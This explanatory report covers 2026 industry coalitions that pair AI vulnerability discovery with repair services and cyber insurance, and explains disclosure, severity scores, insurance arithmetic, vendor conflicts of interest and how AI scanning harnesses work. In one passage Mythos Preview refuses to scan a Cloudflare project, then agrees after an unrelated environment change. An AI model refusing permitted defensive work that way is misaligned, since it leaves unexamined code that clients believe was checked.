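# Industry coalitions that use AI to find software flaws, help repair them and insure the remaining risk

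## How software flaws are found, fixed and exploited, and how cyber insurance works

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program or its configuration that lets an attacker do something the owner never permitted, such as reading private records or taking control of a machine. Almost every large program contains some. For decades, researchers found these flaws slowly, software makers took even longer to repair them, and the organisations running the software were slow to install the repairs. Some of those organisations also bought insurance against the resulting break-ins.

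In 2026 AI models became good enough at finding flaws to disrupt that routine. Security vendors began forming coalitions with AI laboratories, consulting firms and, in at least one case, insurers to find and repair flaws before attackers with similar models could exploit them. In Project QuiltWorks, for example, the American security company CrowdStrike combines AI flaw discovery, paid repair and cyber insurance in one offer. Whether such an offer prevents break-ins depends on a sequence of steps much older than AI.

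### The life of one flaw

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library, a block of ready-made code that other programmers build into their own products. Billions of devices use it. Part of its job is to check certificates, the digital documents with which a website proves that it belongs to a particular bank or email provider. At some point a programmer made a mistake in the checking code, and the mistake went out into the world with the rest of the library.

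A flaw can stay at this stage for decades. In April 2026, Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, made public a number of flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the wolfSSL flaw when Anthropic used it to examine open-source code. The model also built an exploit, meaning code or a sequence of steps that takes advantage of a flaw. An attacker could use this exploit to forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate to a visitor.

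A model's finding is at first only a candidate, a suspected flaw that no person has confirmed. Under Anthropic's procedure, someone at the company or an outside security firm usually reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after an open-source project. wolfSSL's maintainers then released a patch, and the flaw received a public catalogue number, CVE-2026-5194.

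A patched library protects a device only once the new version is installed on it. The maker of a router or a payment terminal has to add the corrected wolfSSL code, test it and send out an update, and then the owner has to install that update. Anthropic warns on its public dashboard of findings that a released patch may not be widely installed. A system's exposure window is the time during which an attacker can get into it through a flaw, and it can end at a different time for each system. A company can sometimes end it early with a virtual patch, a rule in a network or security product that blocks attacks on the flaw without changing the software itself.

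Attackers can exploit a flaw at any point in this history. A zero-day is a flaw the software's makers don't know about, so no patch exists. An n-day is a flaw with a public patch that some users haven't installed. Sources define "zero-day" differently. Anthropic applies it to any flaw previously unknown to the developers, while *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on findings from Google's threat researchers, reserves it for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them. So when Anthropic announced "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", it was counting previously unknown flaws, whether or not anyone had exploited them.

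N-days are dangerous because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They can compare the old version of a program with the new one, see which lines changed and work back to the flaw. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Greig that attackers may find it easier to have AI tools do this comparison than to hunt for new zero-days. Once a fix is published, attackers may therefore work out how to exploit the flaw before users have installed the fix.

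### Who hears about a flaw, and when

Anyone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell. Publishing it immediately alerts both users and attackers before a fix exists. Telling only the maintainers avoids alerting attackers, but a slow maintainer can then leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and goes public once a fix is out or a deadline has passed. Anthropic describes the convention as publishing 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the patch comes sooner, which gives users some time to update.

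*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Remediation means removing a flaw or its danger, by a patch or some other measure. The handbook also distinguishes the roles involved. A finder discovers the flaw, a reporter notifies the vendor, the vendor prepares the fix, and a deployer (the organisation running the software) installs it. A coordinator may step in when many vendors share the same faulty component or when a vendor stops answering. One organisation can fill several of these roles. The deployer's work starts late because it usually first hears of the flaw when the public does.

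Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is safe only if nobody else finds it in the meantime. CERT/CC cautions that "if one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too", and cheap AI search makes a second discovery more likely. Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines. For flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days if they are critical or high in severity and 45 days otherwise. The target is 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for an extension, and Anthropic will generally hold back full technical details for 30 days after a patch.

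Shorter deadlines help users only if maintainers can keep up, and some maintainers have started changing how flaws are reported to them. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the change at curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. Since 26 October 2026, the project has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity publicly and only more serious ones privately. More than 90 percent of the reports it had received in recent years were rated below "high", so most new reports are now public. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, attributed the change to a wave of submissions, many from researchers using AI tools, and hoped that more people could help with public reports.

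### Numbers for flaws, and numbers for severity

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each listed flaw one record and one number. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the records are meant to let professionals be sure they are discussing the same issue. The programme authorises organisations around the world, many of them software companies, to assign the numbers and write the descriptions. A flaw can be real without having a number, because maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing a notice.

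The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. In its current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score, which people usually quote, describes the flaw itself and leaves out who is attacking and where the software runs. For example, Anthropic's dashboard lists a flaw in Rocket.Chat, a workplace messaging program, with a score of 9.8 because an attacker could skip the login and act as an administrator. The flaw is an emergency for a company that runs Rocket.Chat on the open internet and irrelevant to one that doesn't use the program, but the score is the same for both.

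A high score can also reflect missing information, because NIST's practice has been to assume the worst and give a flaw a 10 when the vendor has published no details. Many new flaws no longer get a NIST score. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering US government technology, reported that under a change announced on 15 April 2026, the agency still lists every CVE but adds scores and product data only to those that meet its priority criteria. NIST (2026) explained that it had been unable to clear a backlog dating from early 2024, in part because submissions kept rising.

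### A cyber insurance policy in numbers

Cyber insurance helps pay for losses when prevention fails. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer buys a one-year cyber policy for $60,000, called the premium. The manufacturer pays the first $100,000 of a loss, called the retention, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit of $5 million.

Attackers break in through an unpatched server and lock the manufacturer's files. Investigators, data recovery and lost production cost $1.6 million, of which the manufacturer bears the $100,000 retention and the insurer pays $1.5 million. If the loss had been $40,000, the insurer would have paid nothing, because the loss would have been smaller than the retention. If it had been $8 million, the insurer would have paid its $5 million limit and the manufacturer would have borne the other $3 million, including the retention. The manufacturer would have borne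 the whole loss if it had resulted from an event the policy excludes, which commonly includes war.

The manufacturer probably bought its policy through a broker, who collected information about the manufacturer's security, took it to several insurers and negotiated terms, usually for a commission. Each insurer then decided whether to cover the manufacturer, at what price and on what terms, a process called underwriting. The insurer that sold the policy bought cover from a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. If the reinsurer has agreed to take 40 percent of the premiums and 40 percent of the claims, it pays $600,000 of the $1.5 million.

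Insurers care about patching because it can lower the expected cost of claims. Suppose that clients like this one have a 2 percent chance of a claim each year, and that the average claim costs the insurer $1.5 million. The expected cost is 0.02 × $1.5 million, or $30,000, which is half the premium. The other half covers commission, staff, reinsurance, the capital that the insurer must hold for bad years, and profit. If a repair programme cut the chance of a claim to 1 percent, the expected cost would fall to $15,000 and the insurer could offer a discount. But the underwriter needs evidence for the 1 percent figure, and a client's statement that it has patched many flaws is weak evidence.

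This arithmetic also assumes that break-ins at different clients are independent. A thousand such policies bring in $60 million in premiums against $30 million in expected claims, but one flaw in a product that all the clients use could lead to 200 claims in the same week, totaling $300 million. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and it gives them a reason, which no single client has, to care about the state of widely used software.

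### What changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected defenders access to the model. The launch text, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it found nearly all of them without human steering. Anthropic kept the model from general release because it expected others to reach similar abilities before long and wanted to give the owners of important software a head start.

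The number of recorded flaws then climbed steeply. In mid-November, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), on the French technology site Clubic, reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 flaws so far that year, more than double the total for all of 2025. Other counts show a similar increase. CVE.ICU, a public tracker that Cornelißen consulted, stood at 97,664 on 14 November, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) gives a year-on-year rise of 105 percent, a figure from Cisco's research unit Talos. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reported a full-year forecast that the count passed months before the year ended.

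Most of the rise came late in the year. Greig reports that Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. If monthly disclosures rose roughly evenly in between, the total at the end of August was about 63,000. Reaching 100,000 by 13 November would then have taken about 15,000 a month, though Google and VulnCheck may count slightly differently. The number of flaws in Microsoft's monthly releases also jumped, from an average of about 100 before June to 1,415 in October, according to Talos.

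Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI search accounts for most of this increase. That is an expert's judgement and hard to check, because a CVE record need not mention the tool that found the flaw. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, lists other causes. The organisations that assign CVE numbers have been clearing backlogs, more projects publish advisories through the code-hosting site GitHub, and there is more software every year. None of these seems likely to double the count within months, so Bressers is probably right about the main cause.

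Glasswing accounts for very little of the total. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs up to 9 November, about half a percent of the year's records. The programme found more than that, but many of its findings are still waiting for review, a patch or the end of a disclosure deadline. Even so, most of the increase evidently came from the many researchers and companies using their own AI tools. The longer list means more work for everyone who has to read it, but not proportionally more attacks, because attackers use only a small share of known flaws.

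### Why the work is split between companies

By May, Anthropic was saying that software security had once been limited by how fast people could find flaws, but now depended on how fast they could verify, disclose and patch the flaws that models found. An AI laboratory can't remove that bottleneck alone, because it doesn't own the code. It can send wolfSSL's maintainers a report and a suggested fix, but the maintainers decide what goes into wolfSSL, and even they can't install the fix on an office router that uses it.

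The other companies face similar limits. A software owner can release a patch, but customers may ignore it. A customer that wants to install every patch but lacks the staff can hire a systems integrator, a consulting or IT services firm that installs, changes and repairs clients' systems. The integrator is good at this work but has no frontier model of its own and needs someone else's list of what to repair. The insurer pays when all of this fails, but it often knows little more about a client's network than what the client wrote on an application form.

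Volunteers who repair an open-source library are unpaid, and the benefit goes to companies they have never heard of and to those companies' insurers. A coalition can, in principle, direct some money and information to the people doing the work. A few organisations need this less. Mozilla, which writes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version with the help of Mythos Preview, and could then send the fixes to users through its own updates. A hospital running software from many suppliers can't do this.

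For most organisations, protection depends on several parties to find flaws, rank them, repair them, install the repairs and insure the remaining risk. A coalition may be very good at finding flaws, but that does not help a client that never installs the patches.

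## Who is in the coalitions and on what terms

CrowdStrike's main business is a security platform called Falcon. Clients install a small program called a sensor on their computers and servers, and Falcon uses the sensors' data to detect and block attacks. CrowdStrike also sells other tools on the platform, including one that searches security logs and one that looks for weak points such as unpatched software. QuiltWorks adds AI models and outside firms to Falcon, and nearly every member of the coalition sells Falcon, works with it or supplies something to it.

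### From five partners to about sixty

CrowdStrike (2026) launched QuiltWorks on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. It named five partners: Accenture, EY and IBM, which are large consulting and IT services firms; Kroll, which advises companies on risk and handles security breaches; and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, said boards everywhere were asking their security chiefs whether their companies were exposed, and presented QuiltWorks as the way to answer them.

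Twelve days later, CrowdStrike (2026) added eight firms. Seven of them (Cognizant, HCLTech, Infosys, KPMG, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro) do much the same work as the consulting firms already in the coalition. The eighth, Armadin, sells an AI tool that continuously tries to break into a client's systems, helping the other members see which weaknesses an intruder could actually exploit.

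Three companies that sell cyber insurance (Coalition, Liberty Mutual Insurance and Resilience) and two insurance brokers (Lockton and Marsh) joined next, as CrowdStrike (2026) announced on 28 May.

QuiltWorks at first mainly suited large companies, the usual clients of firms like Accenture. Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike Expands QuiltWorks Frontier AI Initiative To SMB-Focused Partners*, reported on 13 August that seven distributors and marketplaces were joining to reach small and midsize businesses (SMBs). They were Pax8, TD Synnex, Arrow Electronics, Ignition Technology, Nord Security, Westcon-Comstor and Zip Security. Distributors like these supply managed service providers, the IT firms that look after computers for businesses such as dental practices and small factories, so the small business never deals with CrowdStrike directly.

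These announcements add up to 25 partners, which fits the "more than 25" that Kurtz gave investors on CrowdStrike's earnings call in late August. By late November the coalition had more than doubled. CrowdStrike's public page then listed 15 integrators and consulting firms, 6 insurers and brokers, 26 distributors, resellers and service providers, and 14 technology companies, including Amazon's cloud business AWS and the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. Stoik, the sixth name in the insurance group, was a late arrival. Kudelski Group's *Kudelski Security Joins CrowdStrike Project QuiltWorks to Accelerate Remediation* (2026) announced the Swiss security firm's entry on 4 November.

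At the launch, CrowdStrike said its partner network had more than 10,000 certified professionals. It gave the same figure in May, after eight firms had joined, and again in November. In May it also said these people were already working inside clients' businesses. The 10,000 therefore look like existing staff with CrowdStrike certificates, and the growing list of members is poor evidence that more people are now available to repair software.

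### Anthropic as supplier

The launch announcement names both OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers of the models that power the service, but lists only OpenAI as a member. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, contributed a supporting statement, and Anthropic did not. In May CrowdStrike said it was building Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model into Falcon. At that stage, Anthropic was selling or lending technology to the coalition's leader without having publicly joined the coalition. The distinction between supplier and member has since become less clear, because CrowdStrike's page now has a group called "frontier AI model partners" and credits both laboratories with the models.

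A supplier can raise its prices, change its conditions or withdraw a model, and QuiltWorks' members would have no obvious say. Governments can also interrupt supply. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) links to a company statement about a US export control directive suspending all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Having two laboratories as suppliers gives CrowdStrike some protection against such interruptions.

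QuiltWorks clients have no direct access to the models. According to Alspach, CrowdStrike uses the models in and around Falcon, with software that directs them through an assessment, and partners then work with the results. A small service provider can therefore offer AI scanning without qualifying for access to a restricted model. The client, however, depends on CrowdStrike's account of what the model found.

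### What a customer buys

The product on sale is called the Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience Service. It begins with an assessment, in which experts review the client's security programme and estimate how much repair work the client's staff can handle. For smaller clients, a partner in CrowdStrike's Engagement Licensing Program or a distributor that holds the credentials can do the assessment.

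AI models then scan the client's software. CrowdStrike's short data sheet, *Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience Service*, limits the scan to "a defined scope of applications and code bases". If a retailer includes its website but leaves out an old stock-control system, the scan can't find flaws in that system, however good the model is.

The scan produces candidate findings, some of which will be wrong. According to CrowdStrike, its red team, specialists who attack systems with the owner's permission, then helps confirm which findings are real and rank them by how easily an attacker could exploit each flaw, whether attackers are active in that area, and how much a break-in would harm the business.

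CrowdStrike recommends mitigations, and the client can apply some of them with automated workflows or with Falcon for IT, a tool for making changes across many machines. But if the flaw is in an application's code, one of the service partners or the client's own developers must fix it. It is unclear from CrowdStrike's public description whether the subscription covers a partner's labour. For a company with a lot of badly written in-house software, that labour could be the largest part of the bill.

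The last item is a report for the board of directors, which uses the findings to describe how exposed the company is. The report is useful because repairs often need money or permission to take a system offline, and senior management may have to make those decisions.

In May CrowdStrike said the insurance partners would estimate a client's possible financial losses, help decide which exposures to fix first, use security data in underwriting, and feed claims data back into the process. It announced no new policy, premium or discount, and a client that wants cover still has to buy it separately from an insurer. So far, the "one offer" is closer to a set of introductions and planned data-sharing than to a single contract.

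CrowdStrike's favourite example of the service at work is an unnamed Fortune 100 company, a client of EY, which identified nearly 45 million vulnerabilities within hours. That is about 450 times the number of flaws recorded worldwide in 2026 up to mid-November, so the figure almost certainly counts each flaw once for every machine that has it. Kurtz later told investors that EY had used frontier models together with Falcon Exposure Management, CrowdStrike's existing product for finding weak points, so the total doesn't show how much the AI contributed. CrowdStrike sensibly concluded that the client couldn't patch everything and had to choose which flaws to fix.

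### Paying with credits

CrowdStrike sells the service as a 12-month renewable subscription and accepts "Falcon Flex dollars" for it. The launch announcement gives no price. According to CrowdStrike's Flex data sheet, clients negotiate a spending commitment in advance and draw it down over time on any of the company's products and services, including ones released after they signed.

A hypothetical hospital group has committed $3 million over three years and has $800,000 of it unspent. If its board starts worrying about AI-discovered flaws, the security chief can put some of the remaining money into a QuiltWorks assessment without opening a new purchasing process. According to the data sheet, customers can shorten or skip the procurement cycle and the legal reviews. This helps in an emergency, because a hospital that spends four months comparing bids stays exposed for four more months.

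The arrangement that allows that speed also weakens competition. The hospital has already committed the money to CrowdStrike, so a rival's assessment would need new budget, and the purchasing department never gets to ask whether another firm would do it better or cheaper. Using credits faster also means the hospital needs more of them sooner. On the August call, Kurtz said that clients who switched from ordinary subscriptions to Flex increased the yearly value of their CrowdStrike subscriptions by more than 40 percent on average. They typically made their first new Flex commitment after eight months. Some of these clients were probably planning to expand anyway, so Flex may not have caused the whole increase.

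The same credits reach small businesses indirectly. Daniel Danielli, CrowdStrike's vice president for global scale partnerships, told Alspach that distributors buy large pools of Flex credits and divide them among thousands of small service providers, who use them to serve their own clients.

### Rules that CrowdStrike hasn't published

CrowdStrike's page describes QuiltWorks as an industry coalition led by CrowdStrike and "neither a product nor a single service". It gives no charter, shared budget, voting rules, targets or requirements for remaining a member. The clearest published condition covers only who may carry out assessments.

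This may be normal for what QuiltWorks seems to be, a network of commercial agreements between one company and its partners. Those agreements presumably contain duties that neither side publishes. A vendor that leads its own programme does not need a vote. Still, the word "coalition" suggests something more like an industry association, and a client or an outsider would sometimes want to know the rules.

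The QuiltWorks announcements set no common rule for disclosing flaws that members find in a client's systems. If a scan at a bank finds a flaw in an open-source library that thousands of other companies use, someone has to tell the maintainers and decide whether to warn other QuiltWorks clients before the public. Anthropic has published disclosure deadlines for flaws that its own Claude models discover.

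An insurer might want a manufacturer to install a patch at once, while the integrator expects it to stop the production line. Michael Isensee of KPMG touched on this problem in a statement on joining, writing of making rapid and possibly disruptive repairs "coexist with business realities". The manufacturer would presumably decide for itself, but the public material doesn't specify whether a refusal would affect its insurance cover.

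The lack of targets is the more serious gap. CrowdStrike could promise, for example, that half of all critical findings will be fixed within 30 days, and report each quarter whether its clients met that target. So far, in its announcements and earnings calls, it has reported the number of partners, the 45 million findings at one client and the value of contracts under negotiation, all of which can rise without any client becoming harder to attack.

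### Palo Alto Networks' alliance and the laboratories' own programmes

Palo Alto Networks, an American security company that sells firewalls, leads the closest rival, the Frontier AI Alliance. The alliance started with Accenture, Deloitte, IBM, NTT DATA and PwC. In its 13 May post *Beyond the Frontier* (2026), the company added Cognizant, HCLTech, Kyndryl, Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys, McKinsey, Orange Cyberdefense and Wipro. In a familiar arrangement, Palo Alto Networks provides its security products and early access to AI models, its Unit 42 experts help find and fix weaknesses faster, and the consulting firms do much of the work at the client.

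Palo Alto Networks has since built on this. Telecompaper's *Palo Alto debuts agentic offensive platform with access to Claude Mythos* describes a continuous Unit 42 service that uses both restricted models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6-Cyber, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The service's software picks the model best suited to each scan. On 19 August, Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced a separate Frontier AI Critical Defense Program.

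None of the 13 firms on Palo Alto Networks' May list is an insurer or insurance broker. So when CrowdStrike claimed later that month to have the only framework with financial protection, the claim was plausible, at least against this competitor. Palo Alto Networks said it would keep adding partners, so an insurer may have joined since.

Organisations admitted to Project Glasswing use the model to examine their own code. Anthropic doesn't use the project to sell repairs to hospitals or retailers. About 50 organisations had access in April, and on 2 June Anthropic announced roughly 150 more, in over 15 countries. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The new group includes providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and many companies and nonprofits whose code others depend on. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could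 affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic presented this arrangement as temporary. In June it expected many rivals to catch up within 6 to 12 months, and it wanted to release such abilities generally once it had safeguards against misuse. It also planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them. Through a separate Cyber Verification Program, it planned to give more organisations access for specific defensive tasks.

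OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak Access, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives defenders models for finding vulnerabilities. The name causes some confusion because people also call the models "Daybreak". CrowdStrike was an original member of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes, and on its June earnings call Kurtz said it was the only security company that both had chosen from the start. The advantage can't have lasted long, because by 13 May Palo Alto Networks was testing Anthropic's Mythos and, through OpenAI's programme, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

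A vendor gets a model from Anthropic or OpenAI through an access programme. It uses the model to build a scanning service, which it sells to clients through its coalition.

| | Project QuiltWorks | Frontier AI Alliance | Project Glasswing | Daybreak Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Type | Vendor's coalition | Vendor's coalition | Access programme | Access programme |
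| Participants | About 60 firms (November 2026) | 13 consulting and IT firms (May 2026) | About 200 organisations (June 2026) | CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, among others |
| What it provides | Assessment, AI scanning, ranking, guided repair, board report | AI scanning, help with repair, security products | A restricted model for scanning one's own code | Restricted models for finding flaws |
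| Who can use it | Paying clients, directly or through a partner | Paying clients | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Defenders that OpenAI trusts |
| Insurance | Six insurers and brokers | No insurer on the May list | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

### Nine firms on both sides

Nine of the 13 firms on Palo Alto Networks' list also appear on the QuiltWorks page: Accenture, Cognizant, HCLTech, IBM, Infosys, NTT DATA, Orange Cyberdefense, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro. The other four are Deloitte, Kyndryl, McKinsey and PwC.

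Joining both coalitions makes commercial sense for the integrators, whose clients already use different security products. It also somewhat weakens the claim that either vendor is uniting the industry. If Wipro has 500 people who can repair application code (an invented number), joining a second coalition doesn't give it any more. This hardly matters in a quiet month, but after a flaw is found in a widely used product, clients of both coalitions would be competing for the same 500 people.

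An integrator that works with both vendors could compare their offers honestly for a client, and it doesn't depend on either one for all its business. But NTT DATA may not be fully neutral. *Palo Alto Networks and NTT Data target $1B in joint AI security* (Cooney, 2026) reports that the two companies hope to reach $1 billion in joint sales by the end of 2029. They are making joint investments, and NTT DATA will get early access to new features of Palo Alto Networks' platform. A client that asks NTT DATA which vendor to choose should know about the sales target.

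### Selling the diagnosis and the cure

An obvious objection to both coalitions is that they look like sales channels. The company that assesses a client's exposure also sells the products that reduce it, and a client with no security experts of its own can't easily check the assessment.

CrowdStrike's own statements to investors are good evidence for the objection. In June, Kurtz said that EY's work at the Fortune 100 company was also speeding up that client's adoption of CrowdStrike's log-search product. Kroll also brought CrowdStrike into a clothing manufacturer, which was becoming a new customer because of a QuiltWorks assessment. In the company's quarterly results (CrowdStrike, 2026), Kurtz cited the coalition and record subscription growth as signs of its "AI inflection point".

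By late August, CrowdStrike and its QuiltWorks partners were working on possible contracts worth nearly $400 million in total, many of which may never be signed. Burt Podbere, CrowdStrike's chief financial officer, said demand for the company's AI readiness and incident response services was creating more opportunities to sell software. Professional services brought in $71 million that quarter, about 5 percent of CrowdStrike's $1.47 billion in revenue, while subscriptions brought in $1.4 billion. An assessment can therefore bring the company far more revenue through later software sales than through its own fee.

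The partners have their own incentives. An integrator earns more when there is more to repair, and a distributor earns more when it sells more credits. Kroll decided to move all its clients from a competing product to Falcon and then more than tripled its spending with CrowdStrike, so it too has reason to prefer remedies that run on Falcon. Stevens (2026), in *Project QuiltWorks brings enterprise context to Falcon*, reports that QuiltWorks is now how clients take up newer CrowdStrike products such as SafeMind, a set of attack and defence models. In November, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, one of the coalition's technology partners, and told investors that the deal would let it offer Falcon to about 8,000 Zscaler customers.

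None of this shows that any client got bad advice. A competent client would notice invented flaws, so any distortion is more likely to be subtle. An assessor might recommend a new Falcon module when a free configuration change would be enough, or tell a board about 45 million findings when only a few hundred matter.

The members reply that the work is too big for any one company. Danielli told Alspach that no single technology, partner or organisation would solve the problem. Mayank Agarwal of Infosys told Stevens, in an article that carries a paid-media disclosure, that Infosys supplies knowledge of the client's business that CrowdStrike's technology can't provide alone. An integrator that has worked inside a company for years may know, for instance, that an old server runs the payroll and mustn't restart on the last day of the month, information that a model won't get from reading the code.

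The work does have to be divided, but a client could divide it just as well by hiring an assessor that sells no security products, then choosing someone else to do the repairs. Accounting rules have long limited the consulting that firms such as EY and KPMG may sell to companies whose books they audit, but QuiltWorks has published no equivalent rules.

The better argument for using vendors as assessors is their access to stronger models. In the spring of 2026 the strongest models for finding flaws were restricted, and CrowdStrike had them while most independent assessors presumably didn't. A client could choose a neutral assessor with a weaker model or one with a conflict of interest and a stronger model. The second choice was reasonable in an emergency, but it becomes harder to defend as the laboratories open their models to more organisations.

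Insurers could be a useful check inside the coalition, because they may have to pay for a break-in at a client whose software was badly repaired. Brokers have less at stake, since they don't pay claims. The insurance side is also partly tied to the sales effort. Kurtz told investors in August that law firms and insurance brokers praise CrowdStrike's incident response, which then brings in new customers for its products.

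A client can partly protect itself without waiting for the coalition to write rules. It can ask which findings it could fix without buying anything, have its own developers make some of the repairs, and pay a firm with no stake in the sale to retest a sample of the rest.

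## How AI models find flaws and how often they are right

CrowdStrike describes the scan in its QuiltWorks service only in outline. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, has given much more detail about its own scan. As a Project Glasswing partner, it ran Claude Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its repositories, where developers keep a program's source code.

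Cloudflare (2026) reports in *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* that in its first attempts, with earlier models, it simply pointed a coding agent at a repository and asked for vulnerabilities. A coding agent is a model that can read files and run commands on its own. The agent found some vulnerabilities but examined very little of the code, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Cloudflare estimates that one session on a 100,000-line program usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the code before the agent reaches that limit. The agent may then lose track of its earlier findings.

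Cloudflare used a harness, which is software that splits the search for flaws into small tasks, starts an agent for each one, gives it tools and instructions, and collects the results.

### From a map of the code to a report

When AI agents look for flaws in a hypothetical hospital website where patients upload documents for their doctors, one agent first reads the code from the top down and writes a guide for the others. The guide explains how to build the program, where outside data comes in, and which parts trust which others.

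The next step is to work out what an attacker might want, in this case probably other patients' records or control of the server. Anthropic offers qualifying customers a tool that picks out likely targets in the code and prioritizes the model's work.

The harness then starts the agents that look for flaws, which Cloudflare calls hunters. Each hunter checks one part of the code against one kind of attack. For example, one might check whether the download page ever gives a patient another patient's file. About fifty hunters work at once, and each can start a few helpers. Cloudflare found that narrow questions produce much better work than a general request to find vulnerabilities.

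A hunter agent that suspects a flaw writes a small program to trigger it, called a proof of concept, and runs it in a separate scratch area. If nothing happens, the hunter revises its theory and tries again. A second agent, which has different instructions and can't report flaws of its own, then rereads the code and tries to disprove the finding. Cloudflare found that having a second agent challenge the first worked far better than telling one agent to be careful.

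The harness also sends agents back to parts of the code that the hunters covered thinly, because models tend to drift towards kinds of attack that have already worked. It merges findings that have the same root cause. Another agent then checks whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage, since a mistake in a function that no outsider can reach may be harmless. The last agent writes a report in a fixed format.

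Palo Alto Networks has a similar system called NOVA. According to Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, NOVA replays each proof of concept in a clean environment and drafts a patch, with no human involvement until the final review. Unit 42 runs it inside several layers of isolation because it handles untrusted code and working exploits.

Even with this checking, some findings are wrong. Cloudflare saw consistently more false alarms in programs written in languages such as C and C++, which let programmers make memory mistakes that newer languages prevent. Models also tend to report flaws whether or not the code has any, often hedging with "possibly" or "potentially". Cloudflare deliberately sets its harness to over-report because it prefers extra checking to missing a flaw.

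A scan can also have gaps because the model refuses part of the work. Mythos Preview refused to examine one Cloudflare project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. A client should therefore ask which tasks the model refused, because a scan may report no flaws in code that the model never examined.

The harness may matter as much as the model. Cloudflare also tried other frontier models in its harness, and they found quite a few of the same flaws as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was combining several small flaws into one working attack. The overlap in findings somewhat weakens the case for hiring a security vendor just because it has a restricted model. An independent assessor with a good harness and a public model could probably find many of the same flaws, though it might have more trouble proving which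 ones are dangerous.

### Why vendors use several models

Unit 42 compared models on 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 confirmed flaws, including 185 that no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. Together, the models therefore found at least 328 different flaws (235 plus 93), and the most productive one missed more than a quarter of them.

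Differences between models may not explain all of this, because a model can miss a flaw on one run and find it on the next. A fair test of a mixed team would compare it with repeated runs of a single model. Still, the result shows how incomplete one scan can be. A true-positive rate measures the share of reported flaws that are real, so a client cannot use it to judge how many flaws the scan missed.

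Vendors also divide the work by type of task. In NOVA, different models can act as code reviewer, exploit writer or judge, depending on what each does best. Using a different model as the reviewer also makes it less likely that the first model's mistake will be repeated. Models disagreed most on larger programs, where there is more for each one to miss.

### Scanning a company's systems

A hospital usually has the source code for very little of the software it runs. It buys most programs in compiled form, as machine instructions that are much harder to read. daily.dev's *Fracturing Software Security With Frontier AI Models*, a summary of another Unit 42 report, says frontier models are very good at finding flaws in open source code but bring only marginal gains on compiled programs.

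A scan of a company's systems therefore looks for more than software flaws. SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks to run OpenAI cyber models inside customer networks* (2026) describes a Unit 42 service that also searches for misconfigurations, leaked credentials and unmanaged equipment. The consultants then simulate an attack to see how far an intruder could get. At our hospital, a forgotten test server and an old password might each look minor, but an intruder who found the password on that server could use it to open the patient database.

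Unit 42 told customers that 36 percent of the exposures it had identified matched no known CVE. These are not necessarily newly discovered software flaws, because the CVE catalogue lists only flaws in products. One hospital's leaked password, for example, would never have a CVE number.

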